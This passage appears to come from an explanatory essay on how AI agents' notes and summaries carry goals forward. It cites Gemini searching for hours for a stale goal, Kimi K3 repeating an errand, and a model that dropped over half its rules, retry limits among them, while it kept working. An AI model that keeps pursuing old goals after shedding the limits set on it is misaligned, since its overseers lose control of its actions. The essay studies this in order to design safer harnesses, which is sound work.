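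For someone running an agent, why it keeps notes may matter less than whether it has somewhere to keep them. Storage lets an agent continue earlier work whether it values its memory, follows an instruction or merely reads whatever the harness puts in its prompt. Gemini's list of goals could shape what it did after the next summary even if Gemini didn't want anything.

The same is true of stored mistakes and of goals that no longer make sense. Gemini searched for TEA for many hours because the search was in its goals and summaries, and Kimi K3 went back to repeat an errand because one old line had returned to its notes. To stop an agent from pursuing a goal, a developer may have to remove the goal from everything the harness loads, since one remaining copy can bring it back.

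An agent that relies on summaries could keep its goal long after it has lost the limits on how to pursue it. The model restates its current goal in each summary, but it may not mention a rule such as a retry limit for weeks. Zahn and Chana's model lost more than half of its rules in three rounds and kept working. The obvious precaution is to put the limits where the model cannot rewrite them. Joel Zhang did this when he told Gemini in its system prompt to play as a newcomer, and the harness repeated that instruction at every step, however many summaries Gemini had written.
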